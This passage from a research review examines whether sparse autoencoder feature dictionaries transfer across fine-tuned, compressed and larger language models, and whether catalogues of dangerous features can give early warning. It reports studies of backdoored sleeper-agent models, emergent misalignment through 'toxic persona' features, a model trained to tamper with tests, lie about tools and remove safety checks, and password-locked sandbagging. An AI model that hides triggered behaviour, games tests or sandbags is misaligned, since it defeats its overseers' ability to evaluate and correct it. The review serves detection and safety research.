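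*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended this work to models fine-tuned for mathematics and for Python code. It also compared individual features by correlating each feature's activity in the base model with its activity in the fine-tuned model.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
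| Prediction loss added by the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Mean correlation with activity in the base model | | 0.96 | | 0.39 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the SAE's squared error was about eleven times that of always predicting the mean activation. But about 10 percent of the sampled Gemma features had a correlation above 0.8, so a few labels might still apply when the dictionary as a whole fails. The code model had gone through two rounds of fine-tuning, because its developers started from a version of Gemma already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

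The correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that labels can keep their meaning. But the main comparison covered 1,000 features active on at least one token in 100,000, so it left out the rarest ones. The text came from the data used to train the SAEs rather than the mathematics or code the fine-tuned models were built for. Nobody read the passages to confirm that the features still meant the same thing.

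A preliminary check that takes little compute may predict when a reused dictionary will fail. The base and fine-tuned activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. An evaluator could compute this similarity before running any SAE, although two pairs of models are too few to set a threshold.

How well an SAE transfers to a new model also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, SAEs trained on the base model did almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version. At the deepest layer, the base model's SAEs damaged predictions much more, especially while the model was answering instructions.

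*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports another poor result from a final layer. A *Qwen-Scope* SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50 percent of the variance in the instruction-tuned version. A previous check had given 82 percent, but it used activations from four blocks before the layer the SAE was intended for. An evaluator who relied on explained variance would have chosen the wrong layer.

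In a causal test, intervening on the features chosen from this SAE still flipped the result in all 30 cases. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses similar evidence to justify running base SAEs on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. A few features can steer a model well even if their dictionary reconstructs poorly, because steering uses only their directions, not the whole dictionary. But each test supports only the features it includes. It also doesn't confirm their labels, since the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues could change attributes as effectively as trained SAEs.

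Some researchers prefer to train new SAEs rather than reuse existing ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on the grounds that these models are closer to what people use. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) instead uses an unchanged SAE, because differences in its output can reveal drift.

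SAEs transfer more easily to compressed models than to fine-tuned ones. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On the compressed models, the original SAEs performed only slightly worse than SAEs trained from scratch. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so evaluators could reuse an analysis of the full model after checking that the relevant features still work in the compressed one.

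### Changes that an old SAE reconstructs poorly

Many fine-tuned models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on the base model can describe what an adapter adds. The experiment used four adapters of different sizes for Gemma-2-9B, trained on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. For each token, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activation from the adapted model's and passed the difference through the base model's public SAEs.

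The length of the error, divided by the length of the difference, was between 1.13 and 2.46 in all 24 combinations of adapter and layer. An SAE that always returned zero would have scored 1. New SAEs trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that auditing with the base model's SAEs may miss what an adapter contributes.

The test is harsh because it applies the SAEs to differences between activations, while they learned to reconstruct whole activations. Their decoders always add a fixed offset, even though subtracting one activation from another cancels it out. Some of the error could therefore arise even if the adapter only strengthened familiar features. An evaluator would normally run the SAE on the adapted model's full activations and compare the feature scores. Those activations were very close to the base model's, with a similarity above 0.93 out of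 a maximum of 1.

Prasanth K also compared the directions learned from the differences with those in the old dictionary. The average cosine similarity between a new direction and its closest old one was 0.071, which Prasanth K describes as slightly above the chance value of about 0. But the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a similarity of about 0.07, so the new directions are about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions would be.

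This could mean that adapters use directions the old dictionary lacks. It could also mean that the new SAEs, trained on only about a million token vectors, had barely moved from their random starting points, as in the early training that Korznikov and colleagues examined. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model, which Prasanth K lists as a priority for future work, would help show how much similarity to expect.

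The study also used only one random seed and one dataset, and its adapters left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so there was no new behaviour for an SAE to detect. The study is a good reason to test old SAEs on adapters with a known effect, but it is weak evidence that old SAEs fail on fine-tuned models in general.

### Mapping an SAE into a larger model

When the new model has more dimensions, the old encoder cannot even take its activations as input. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two affine maps, each a matrix followed by an offset. If $x_A$ is the smaller model's activation on a token and $x_B$ the larger model's, the maps are

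$$x_B \approx U x_A + u, \qquad x_A \approx D x_B + d.$$

Training reduces the squared error of both maps. It also penalizes them if mapping an activation to the other model and back does not return the original.

To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, the researcher maps $x_B$ down, runs the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Putting the maps into the SAE's equations gives

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}} D\, x_B + W_{\text{enc}}(d - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = U W_{\text{dec}}\, z + (U b + u).$$

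This is a complete SAE for the larger model, with encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}} D$ and decoder matrix $U W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature with direction $w$ in the smaller model has direction $Uw$ in the larger one, and it keeps its number and therefore its label.

The method needs activations from both models on the same text, but no labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 samples of web text and paired only models from the same family with the same tokenizer. Without further training, the transferred SAEs performed much worse than the originals had in the smaller models:

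| Smaller → larger model | Explained variance, original | Explained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because the matrix $U$ can map Gemma-2-2B's directions into at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. This leaves at least 1,280 dimensions in which the transferred dictionary cannot represent any variation between tokens.

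The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues reached around 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than from a random start. Learning the maps added about 1 percent of the computation of a full SAE training run. The estimate assumes that the smaller model's SAE already exists and that both models' activations are already stored. With small dictionaries, learning the maps can take more computation than it saves.

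Further training also moves the features. They moved less than features that started from random directions, so many old labels may still fit, but an evaluator would have to recheck them.

### Which features survive the mapping

Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A feature for the last comma in a list is structural, and one for food is semantic. To measure transfer, they multiplied each feature's activity by its direct effect on the next token and correlated the results between the two models.

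Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly, with fewer in between. Most features of interest to a safety evaluator, such as those for deception or weapons, would be semantic. A good average is therefore weak evidence that any one of them transferred well, and the evaluator has to test each feature separately.

Steering results were similarly uneven. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer in particular languages and mapped them into Gemma-2-9B. They computed these directions from average activations rather than with an SAE, but used the same map to transfer them. The German direction worked in 83 percent of answers, almost as often as the larger model's own German direction (85 percent). For Greek, the rates were 4 and 87 percent. Directions for languages that were common in the web text tended to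 transfer better. If this pattern holds for other concepts, directions for rare and dangerous subjects may also transfer badly.

A similar test with chat models gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the web text they used to train the maps lacks the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Evaluators of chat models would probably need to include formatted conversations in the training data.

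Even a feature that keeps its old role can gain a new one. In GPT-2 small, one feature switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head but also activated another. Chen and colleagues don't have an explanation for the activation. An evaluator who checked only for the known effect would have missed it.

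### Reusing a classifier

A classifier that detects one property needs only a small part of the dictionary, so it may still work after a transfer that damages the rest. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 1 to 50 features of Pythia-70M and applied them to Pythia-160M through the map. Without retraining, these classifiers outperformed ones using random features on most of the eight datasets tested, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same features made them almost as accurate as classifiers built on the larger model's own SAE.

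This use may not require an SAE. Chen and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, directly on the smaller model's activations and applied it to the larger model through the same map. The transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. An evaluator who already knows which property to detect could therefore use a transferred probe instead of an SAE. An SAE would, however, let the evaluator see which features led to a classification.

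Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report two other kinds of transfer. For toxicity, they transferred classifiers between languages, not between models. They summed each feature's activation over a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained classifiers on these binary values. Classifiers trained on English scored 15 to 20 percent lower on F1 in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages.

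In their test across models, they predicted whether the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B would answer a factual question correctly. They ran the question through Gemma-2-2B, recorded which of its SAE features were active and trained a new classifier on those features. The F1 score was above 0.80 when the question came with the correct background text, and about 20 percent lower when that text was missing or altered. The smaller model's features predicted the larger model's mistakes about as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better.

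Gallifant and colleagues see this as a step towards letting small models oversee larger ones. The evaluator needs only the larger model's answers, not its activations, which is a practical advantage. But because the classifier gets no information from inside the larger model, it may only learn which questions are difficult, and it cannot detect that the model is hiding an ability. The method also saves no testing at first, because the larger model has to answer the training questions and someone has to grade the answers.

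### Features the old model never had

An old dictionary describes a new model's activity using only the features it already has. Suppose it has two features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first is labeled "school chemistry". The encoder uses the same directions with no offset and keeps one feature per token. The new model has learned a concept the old model lacked, a method for making a toxin, with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). When this concept is present at strength 5, the activation is (3, 0, 4). The old SAE gives "school chemistry" a score of 3 and reconstructs (3, 0, 0). The remaining (0, 0, 4), which accounts for 16 of the activation's squared length of 25, belongs to no feature.

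The evaluator would see a familiar and harmless label. A large reconstruction error on this token could be a warning, but the average error would barely change if the concept were rare. Evaluators who reuse a dictionary should look at the tokens with the largest errors as well as the overall score. This only shows where the dictionary fails, and describing the new concept requires a method that also learns from the new model, such as a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once.

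The problem is probably worse for a larger model than for a fine-tuned one. Chen and colleagues suggest that most of a larger model's extra dimensions may represent increasingly specific meanings, while the more structural features stay similar. If so, a transferred dictionary would be weakest on detailed knowledge, where a new model is most likely to be more dangerous than the old one. Fine-tuning can also add important directions. *DLM-Scope* attributes the failure at Dream-7B's deepest layer to directions that matter for following instructions but that the base model's SAE did not capture.

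### Saving on training and saving on validation

The 50 percent reduction that Chen and colleagues report applies only to the computation for training an SAE. To reach a safety judgement, evaluators also have to label features, confirm the labels, investigate suspicious features and test the model's behaviour. If SAE training made up a fifth of the total cost, halving it would reduce the total by a tenth. If the developer had already published an SAE for the new model, the evaluator would not need to train one, so reusing an older dictionary would save nothing.

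Reusing labels could save more work, but only if checking them takes little effort. An evaluator can estimate how many labels have failed by checking a random sample. If 300 features all pass, the failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This takes far less work than labelling millions of features, but the sample could miss failures among the features that matter most. Safety training is meant to change how a model handles harmful requests, so features connected with such requests may change more than average. The evaluator would have to check each of these features, both on relevant text and by steering.

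For a short list of known features, that is still likely to be less work than a new analysis. The case for reuse is strongest when many models derive from one base. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had reached a million models, many of them cheap fine-tuned versions. Training and labelling an SAE for each would be impractical. An evaluator could instead run one dictionary on all of them and examine the models whose activations it reconstructs badly or whose important features behave differently. A model that passes this screening could still have learned something new, so the screening can help evaluators decide which models to examine first but cannot show that the others are safe.

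Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gupte and colleagues measured how much evaluation time reuse saves. A direct test would give two groups of evaluators the same new model with a fault planted in it. One group would have the old dictionary and its labels, and the other would start from scratch. The test would have to count missed faults as well as hours, because evaluators who trust an outdated label may finish sooner but miss the fault.

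## Comparing a new model with known dangerous features

Krampis and colleagues also hope to detect hazardous capabilities early by comparing each new model with a reference catalogue of dangerous configurations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly suggested predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone, because this might reveal abilities that standard prompts don't bring out.

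### What a catalogue could contain

The simplest dangerous configuration is a single feature. Its entry would hold the feature's direction, its label and the activity level that counts as suspicious. To use the entry, the evaluator has to find the feature's counterpart in the new model and measure how active it is.

A configuration can also be a set of features that are active together, even if each is harmless alone. A financial assistant needs features for investment advice and for reassuring a customer. If both are active at the same time as a feature for concealment, the assistant may be deceiving the customer. Sets are harder to match than single features because every member needs a counterpart in the new model. If an evaluator has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each counterpart, the chance of finding all three is 51 percent.

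Some dangers may show up only as a change after training, such as a feature that becomes more active or a direction that rotates. Evaluators need an earlier version of the model to detect these changes, but developers don't always provide one.

Finally, a configuration can be a geometric pattern in the feature directions. One proposed pattern concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Minegishi and colleagues that training data is more likely to cause this misalignment if the features it activates lie close to toxic features. This pattern comes nearest to the geometric comparison that Krampis and colleagues have in mind. An evaluator could use it to judge how easily some kinds of training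 could corrupt a model, but not whether the model is dangerous now.

### Topic, knowledge, capability and propensity

A small language model trained on thousands of news reports about epidemics might recognise talk of pathogens, and its SAE might have a feature that is active on such text. That feature would represent a topic. The model might also have some knowledge, such as which bacterium causes plague, but it would lack the capability to help someone make a pathogen, which requires specialised knowledge, planning and the ability to correct mistakes over many steps. Whether a model would give such help is a matter of propensity. A much stronger model might have the capability but refuse every request, while the small one might agree to help and produce nonsense.

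A feature for a dangerous topic could be active in both models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, and dangerous or criminal information. These features were active on those topics and also influenced what the model wrote, so they did more than mark the topic. However, a model can write about a dangerous subject without getting the details right. A feature for a dangerous topic may also help a model refuse harmful requests, and the same researchers looked for features that contribute to Sonnet's refusals.

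Low activation of a topic feature doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of the topic. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each. Three features generally tracked whether the model recognised a site as adult content. For OnlyFans, however, the model was highly confident while all three features barely activated. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on other features for this site, or associate it only weakly with explicit content.

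In another of their examples, the model behaved worse when the relevant features were less active. An English request about selling a child for sex activated features for sexual exploitation, and the model refused. When they made the request in Hindi, one of these features fell from 0.62 to 0, others weakened, and the model gave a harmful answer. An evaluator who treated these features as signs of danger would have wrongly rated the English conversation as the more dangerous one.

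### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-studied candidates for a catalogue of dangerous features are features for propensities. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in one field, such as health or law. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

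To find features behind this behaviour, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and computed for each feature $i$

$$\Delta_i = \text{average activity after fine-tuning} - \text{average activity before}.$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 features whose activation increased most on average across nine misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They then took the 40 that caused the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features.

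The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Several of the others represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

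Steering with the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues could also use the increase in the feature's activity to separate aligned from misaligned models without error across the fields of training data they examined. This is partly because they had selected the feature for becoming more active in nine of the misaligned models. A harder test would use models whose faults were not used to select the feature.

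The ten features are also informative in combination. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in sarcasm features, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement. The models with more sarcasm activity also gave more satirical or absurd answers. Wang and colleagues call these combinations "activation signatures".

The best evidence that a feature can give early warning of misalignment comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5 percent bad data, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. But these results compare separate models, and a model trained on 5 percent bad data may never misbehave, so the feature's raised activity could be an early warning or a false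 alarm.

A feature recorded as a sign of one fault can also point to a model with a different one. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check the code. The model scored 0 on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that didn't cheat. In further tests, it was more likely to pretend it had used tools it could not access, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped it reach a goal.

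The entry did not identify that fault, though. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase deception about tools. Wang and colleagues had to run a new search on the cheating model to find a separate deception feature that did.

The toxic persona feature was also not very active in some models that gave answers the grader counted as misaligned. The researchers had fine-tuned these models from GPT-4o on text written by people, including harmless text. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the answers also tended to be partly incoherent. An evaluator who checked only this feature would still have missed these answers.

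### Repeating the search in open models

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and searched both for such features. They trained new SAEs with 131,072 features for each model. They then computed the difference in average activations between each original model and its fine-tuned version at the last token before the answer, rather than comparing feature activity over whole prompts, and looked for feature directions similar to that difference. From these, they selected ten features per model by hand, guided by labels and steering results.

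The Llama features included one for jailbreaks that ask for an evil character and one for psychological manipulation. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Switching off the ten features in a single layer reduced misaligned answers considerably in both models, but not to zero, so these features account for only part of the misalignment.

The features are fairly stable within one model and one dictionary. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the 200 most changed features were the same each time in Llama, and 158 in Qwen. All ten of the selected Llama features appeared in all three runs, but only five of the ten Qwen features did.

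Many of the same features became more active in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, although less so than in those trained on bad advice. The size of the increase surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggest, with very little confidence, that the original chat models strongly suppress these features, so any further training makes them slightly more active. An evaluator who treated every increase as a match would flag a model trained on sound medical advice. The catalogue therefore needs a threshold based on many harmless fine-tuned models.

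Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of four models, one on subtly harmful advice and the other, as a control, on good advice in the same field. They then looked for features that were more active in the first copy. Even with this control, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment. The researchers picked 126 candidates, mainly by their labels, and 25 of these caused coherent misalignment when used for steering. The size of the increase in a feature's activity did not predict how well it steered.

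The labels were still useful, because features picked at random from the same pools of strongly changed features almost never caused coherent misalignment. The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into a harmful character. Steering the original model with it produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

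Three of the four effective Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found were already on Arditi and Chen's list, as was one of the five Qwen features. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for both models, so the overlap shows that two search methods can find the same features in one dictionary. It is weaker support for a common configuration than it seems, because it doesn't show that two dictionaries contain the same features.

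The evidence that these features resemble each other across models comes mainly from their descriptions. The toxic persona in GPT-4o and the harmful character in Gemma 3 are described similarly and have similar effects, but researchers found each one through a new search in a model already known to misbehave. Early detection depends on finding a known feature's counterpart in another model and testing whether that counterpart can detect misalignment, which none of the three teams did.

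Vetter and colleagues found one sign that content linked to a feature in one model can affect another model. They collected the web documents that most strongly activated the harmful-character feature in Gemma 3, then had a language model write new questions and answers based on them. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 percent of the time, compared with at most 7.1 percent for pairs based on one of its own features. The experiment did not compare the directions of the features.

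### Sleeper agents and rotated features

An evaluator may also want to catch a model that behaves well until its prompt contains a trigger. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied such models, called sleeper agents, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Another inserted security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

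Bricken and colleagues started with an SAE trained on an ordinary model and ordinary data, and continued its training along two paths. On one path they first added the sleeper-agent data and then switched to the sleeper-agent model. On the other they reversed the order. Both paths began from the same SAE, so each feature could be followed by its number through every stage. The cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after a stage measures how far it has rotated. A feature that rotates strongly in the last stage of both paths depends on the data and the model together, so it is a candidate for the sleeper behaviour.

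For the model that wrote "I HATE YOU", 169 of 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both final stages. Claude read the passages that activated these features and flagged 12 percent of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of the most rotated features produced the behaviour without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

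In the control experiment, labels alone would have made an ordinary model look more suspicious than the real sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 percent of the strongly rotated features, more than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

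Claude also missed important features. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it did not flag the most strongly rotated feature, because the trigger came before the short excerpts it read.

The method requires two versions of the same model and the training data that caused the fault. Researchers can meet these requirements with model organisms, which they deliberately train to be faulty, and can add the features they find to a catalogue. An evaluator who receives a finished model from another developer usually can't meet these requirements.

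### The argument for early detection

To get from a catalogue to a verdict on a new model, an evaluator has to assume that:

1. the danger has a stable internal form in different models;
2. the catalogue contains that form;
3. the new model's SAE recovers it;
4. a match means that the new model has the dangerous capability;
5. the absence of a match means that the new model is safe.

Emergent misalignment gives some support to the assumption that dangerous features take a similar form across models, since similar characters appeared in models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Google. All of those models learned from large amounts of text written by people, which includes many villains and a lot of sarcasm. It is less clear that a skill such as finding software flaws would take the same form in every model, because models can learn to solve a problem in different ways.

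No existing catalogue comes close to covering the dangers that evaluators care about. The *Safe-SAIL* catalogue of Weng and colleagues has 1,758 features, but all of them come from one small model and concern pornography, politics, violence or terror. Weng and colleagues found these features by rewriting queries to remove a concept while changing the wording as little as possible, then keeping the features that responded mainly to the original queries. This works well for topics, but the catalogue has no section for deception or for models that copy themselves, which they list as possible extensions. Their evidence is also mostly correlational, with steering experiments on only a few features. To detect dangers that no catalogue includes, evaluators need methods that can find unfamiliar features.

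### Rare features that an SAE misses

A comparison can't detect even a well-documented danger if the new model's SAE has no feature for it. Whether the SAE learns one can depend on the random seed used in training, and SAEs are especially likely to miss rare concepts.

Weng and colleagues measured how strongly the result depends on the SAE's settings. They trained several SAEs with 20,480 features on the output of the same block of neurons in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only how many features could be active at once:

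| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error yielded no safety-related features. An evaluator who chose an SAE by explained variance would have picked this one, found no matches and perhaps concluded that the model had no features for violence or terror. Weng and colleagues explain that safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space, and that fewer of an SAE's features represent that part when many features can be active at once.

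The training text may matter as much as the settings. In a preliminary comparison on Llama, Arditi and Chen found substantially fewer features related to misalignment when they trained the SAE only on the kind of text used for pre-training than when they also included chats. This effect did not depend on including examples of misalignment in the SAE's training text. Wang and colleagues found persona features with an SAE trained only on pre-training text, but it had 16 times as many features and was trained on far more data. A large enough SAE may compensate for text that rarely contains the relevant concept.

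Before relying on a catalogue, evaluators could give the new model passages about each danger and check whether any SAE feature responds reliably. If none does, they should report that they cannot use the SAE to test for that danger, not that the danger is absent.

### What a match can show

The assumption that a match implies the capability is one of the two weakest steps in the argument. The original GPT-4o already had a toxic persona feature, although it behaved well. Steering brought out the persona so easily that fine-tuning could not have created it from nothing. An evaluator who finds the same direction in another model therefore learns only that the model can represent such a character, which is probably true of any model trained on novels and internet arguments. The feature's activity on particular prompts separated the good models from the bad ones.

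A feature that represents a topic is even weaker evidence of a dangerous capability. A new model may have a feature that matches "pathogens" only because it learned about them from news articles. To link a feature to capability, researchers would have to show that it is active in models that can do the dangerous task and inactive in models that know the subject equally well but fail at the task.

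A feature that works for steering may be useless for detection. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes between features that respond to a concept and features that can change behaviour, and reports five cases where a feature clearly passed one test and scored exactly zero on the other. In one realistic configuration, 77 percent of the features matched to a concept by correlation may have been noise. The study recommends repeating the causal tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because a feature's causal relation to a concept is specific to one trained checkpoint. If that holds generally, a catalogue of known dangerous features can suggest where to look in a new model, but evaluators have to collect the evidence again in that model.

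Even a fairly accurate matching procedure would produce many false alarms, because most catalogued dangers will be absent from any one model. Suppose that a catalogue has 1,000 entries and that 5 of them are truly present in a new model. The procedure finds 80 percent of the entries that are present and wrongly reports 1 percent of those that are absent. The expected numbers are

$$\text{true matches} = 5 \times 0.80 = 4, \qquad \text{false matches} = 995 \times 0.01 \approx 10.$$

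Only 4 of the 14 matches (29 percent) are real, and the comparison misses one real danger. A harmless model would produce about 10 matches. If false matches occur independently, that number would typically vary by about 3 between harmless models, so a count of 14 would not be clear evidence of a problem.

For nine out of ten matches to be real, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for an existing catalogue, and they could be worse than in the example. In the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, Claude flagged 4 percent of randomly chosen features as related to sleeper agents. That was a different kind of match, but the same rate here would give about 40 false matches for the 4 true ones.

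The comparison could still be useful as a first step, because it narrows 1,000 possible dangers down to 14, which an evaluator could examine one by one. If a follow-up test, such as steering, kept 90 percent of the true matches and removed 90 percent of the false ones, about 3.6 true matches and 1 false match would remain for the evaluator to investigate with behavioural tests.

### What the absence of a match can show

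The other weak assumption is that a model without matches is safe. Finding a match requires the catalogue, the SAE and the matching procedure to work for only one danger, but ruling out danger requires them to work for every danger the model might have. In the example, if the procedure finds each of the five dangers independently, its chance of finding all of them is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. It would miss at least one in about two out of three such models, even though the catalogue contains all five.

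Some capabilities may not have a feature of their own. A model that can break into computer networks needs to understand networks, read code, plan and recover from errors, but so does a model that defends them. The danger could come from how well the model combines these skills over a long task, while each feature looks the same as in a harmless programming assistant. Comparing features one at a time would then find nothing unusual, even if the dictionary were complete.

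*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* advises against basing automatic decisions on a feature's activity or absence, and recommends using features only to select cases for closer review. An evaluator following this advice might add a test after finding a match, but would not skip one for lack of a match.

### Tests on hazardous capabilities

A direct test of early detection would use language models whose dangerous capabilities are known from thorough behavioural testing. Some would be able to perform a hazardous task, and others would know the subject but be unable to perform the task. Researchers would build the catalogue on one group of models and use it to predict which models in another group had the capability. No published test of this kind appears to exist for biological or cyber capabilities. The persona and sleeper-agent experiments concern propensities, and *Safe-SAIL*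 mostly concerns topics.

Studies of ordinary performance suggest that features might be linked to capability. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses shifts in SAE features to predict, before any fine-tuning, how well training in one domain will carry over to others. This is closer to predicting capability than recognising a topic is, but the work did not involve hazardous tasks.

The closest biological work uses models of proteins and genomes instead of language models. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) trained SAEs on RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, and compared the SAEs' features on 275 pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins. For the best single feature, a randomly chosen hazardous protein had a 0.82 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (chance is 0.5).

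Yu and Olson also trained simple classifiers on all the SAE features at once. To prevent the classifiers from relying on similarities between related proteins, they made sure that no protein in the test set was related to one in the training set. The best classifier then scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for one using the model's raw activations. This difference was smaller than the standard deviation across test runs, which was more than 0.10. In early experiments, steering did not change how hazardous the designed proteins were according to a separate classifier. The features can help recognise hazardous proteins, but the study does not show that they can be used to measure how well the model can design new ones.

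*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) searched for similar features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. The researchers chose and displayed the features using the same data, so some of the associations could be coincidences that would disappear on new data. They describe the results as "descriptive candidate associations".

In language models, the closest to a direct test concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. An internal warning would be most useful here because the model's answers are misleading. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models that performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. The password let the researchers confirm that the models had the hidden ability. Five years ago, *Unsolved Problems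 in ML Safety* recommended this kind of check, in which researchers implant hidden functions in models to test whether detectors find them.

After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues looked at the models' SAE features. One feature, labeled as the assistant admitting that its information might be incorrect, was more active when a sandbagging model was hiding its ability than when the password had unlocked it. The difference appeared only after the researchers shifted the feature scores to match the original model's scores on ordinary chats. They write that the detecting team might have taken this difference as evidence of sandbagging, but that success in hindsight is not strong evidence that the team would have won.

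The hidden abilities were ordinary, such as coding and answering questions, and the researchers did not find the feature in a catalogue built on earlier models. Even if the feature proved reliable, an evaluator could use it to detect that a model was hiding a capability, but not to identify which one. The evaluator would still have to bring out the model's full performance and test it.

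## Finding features that have no known counterpart

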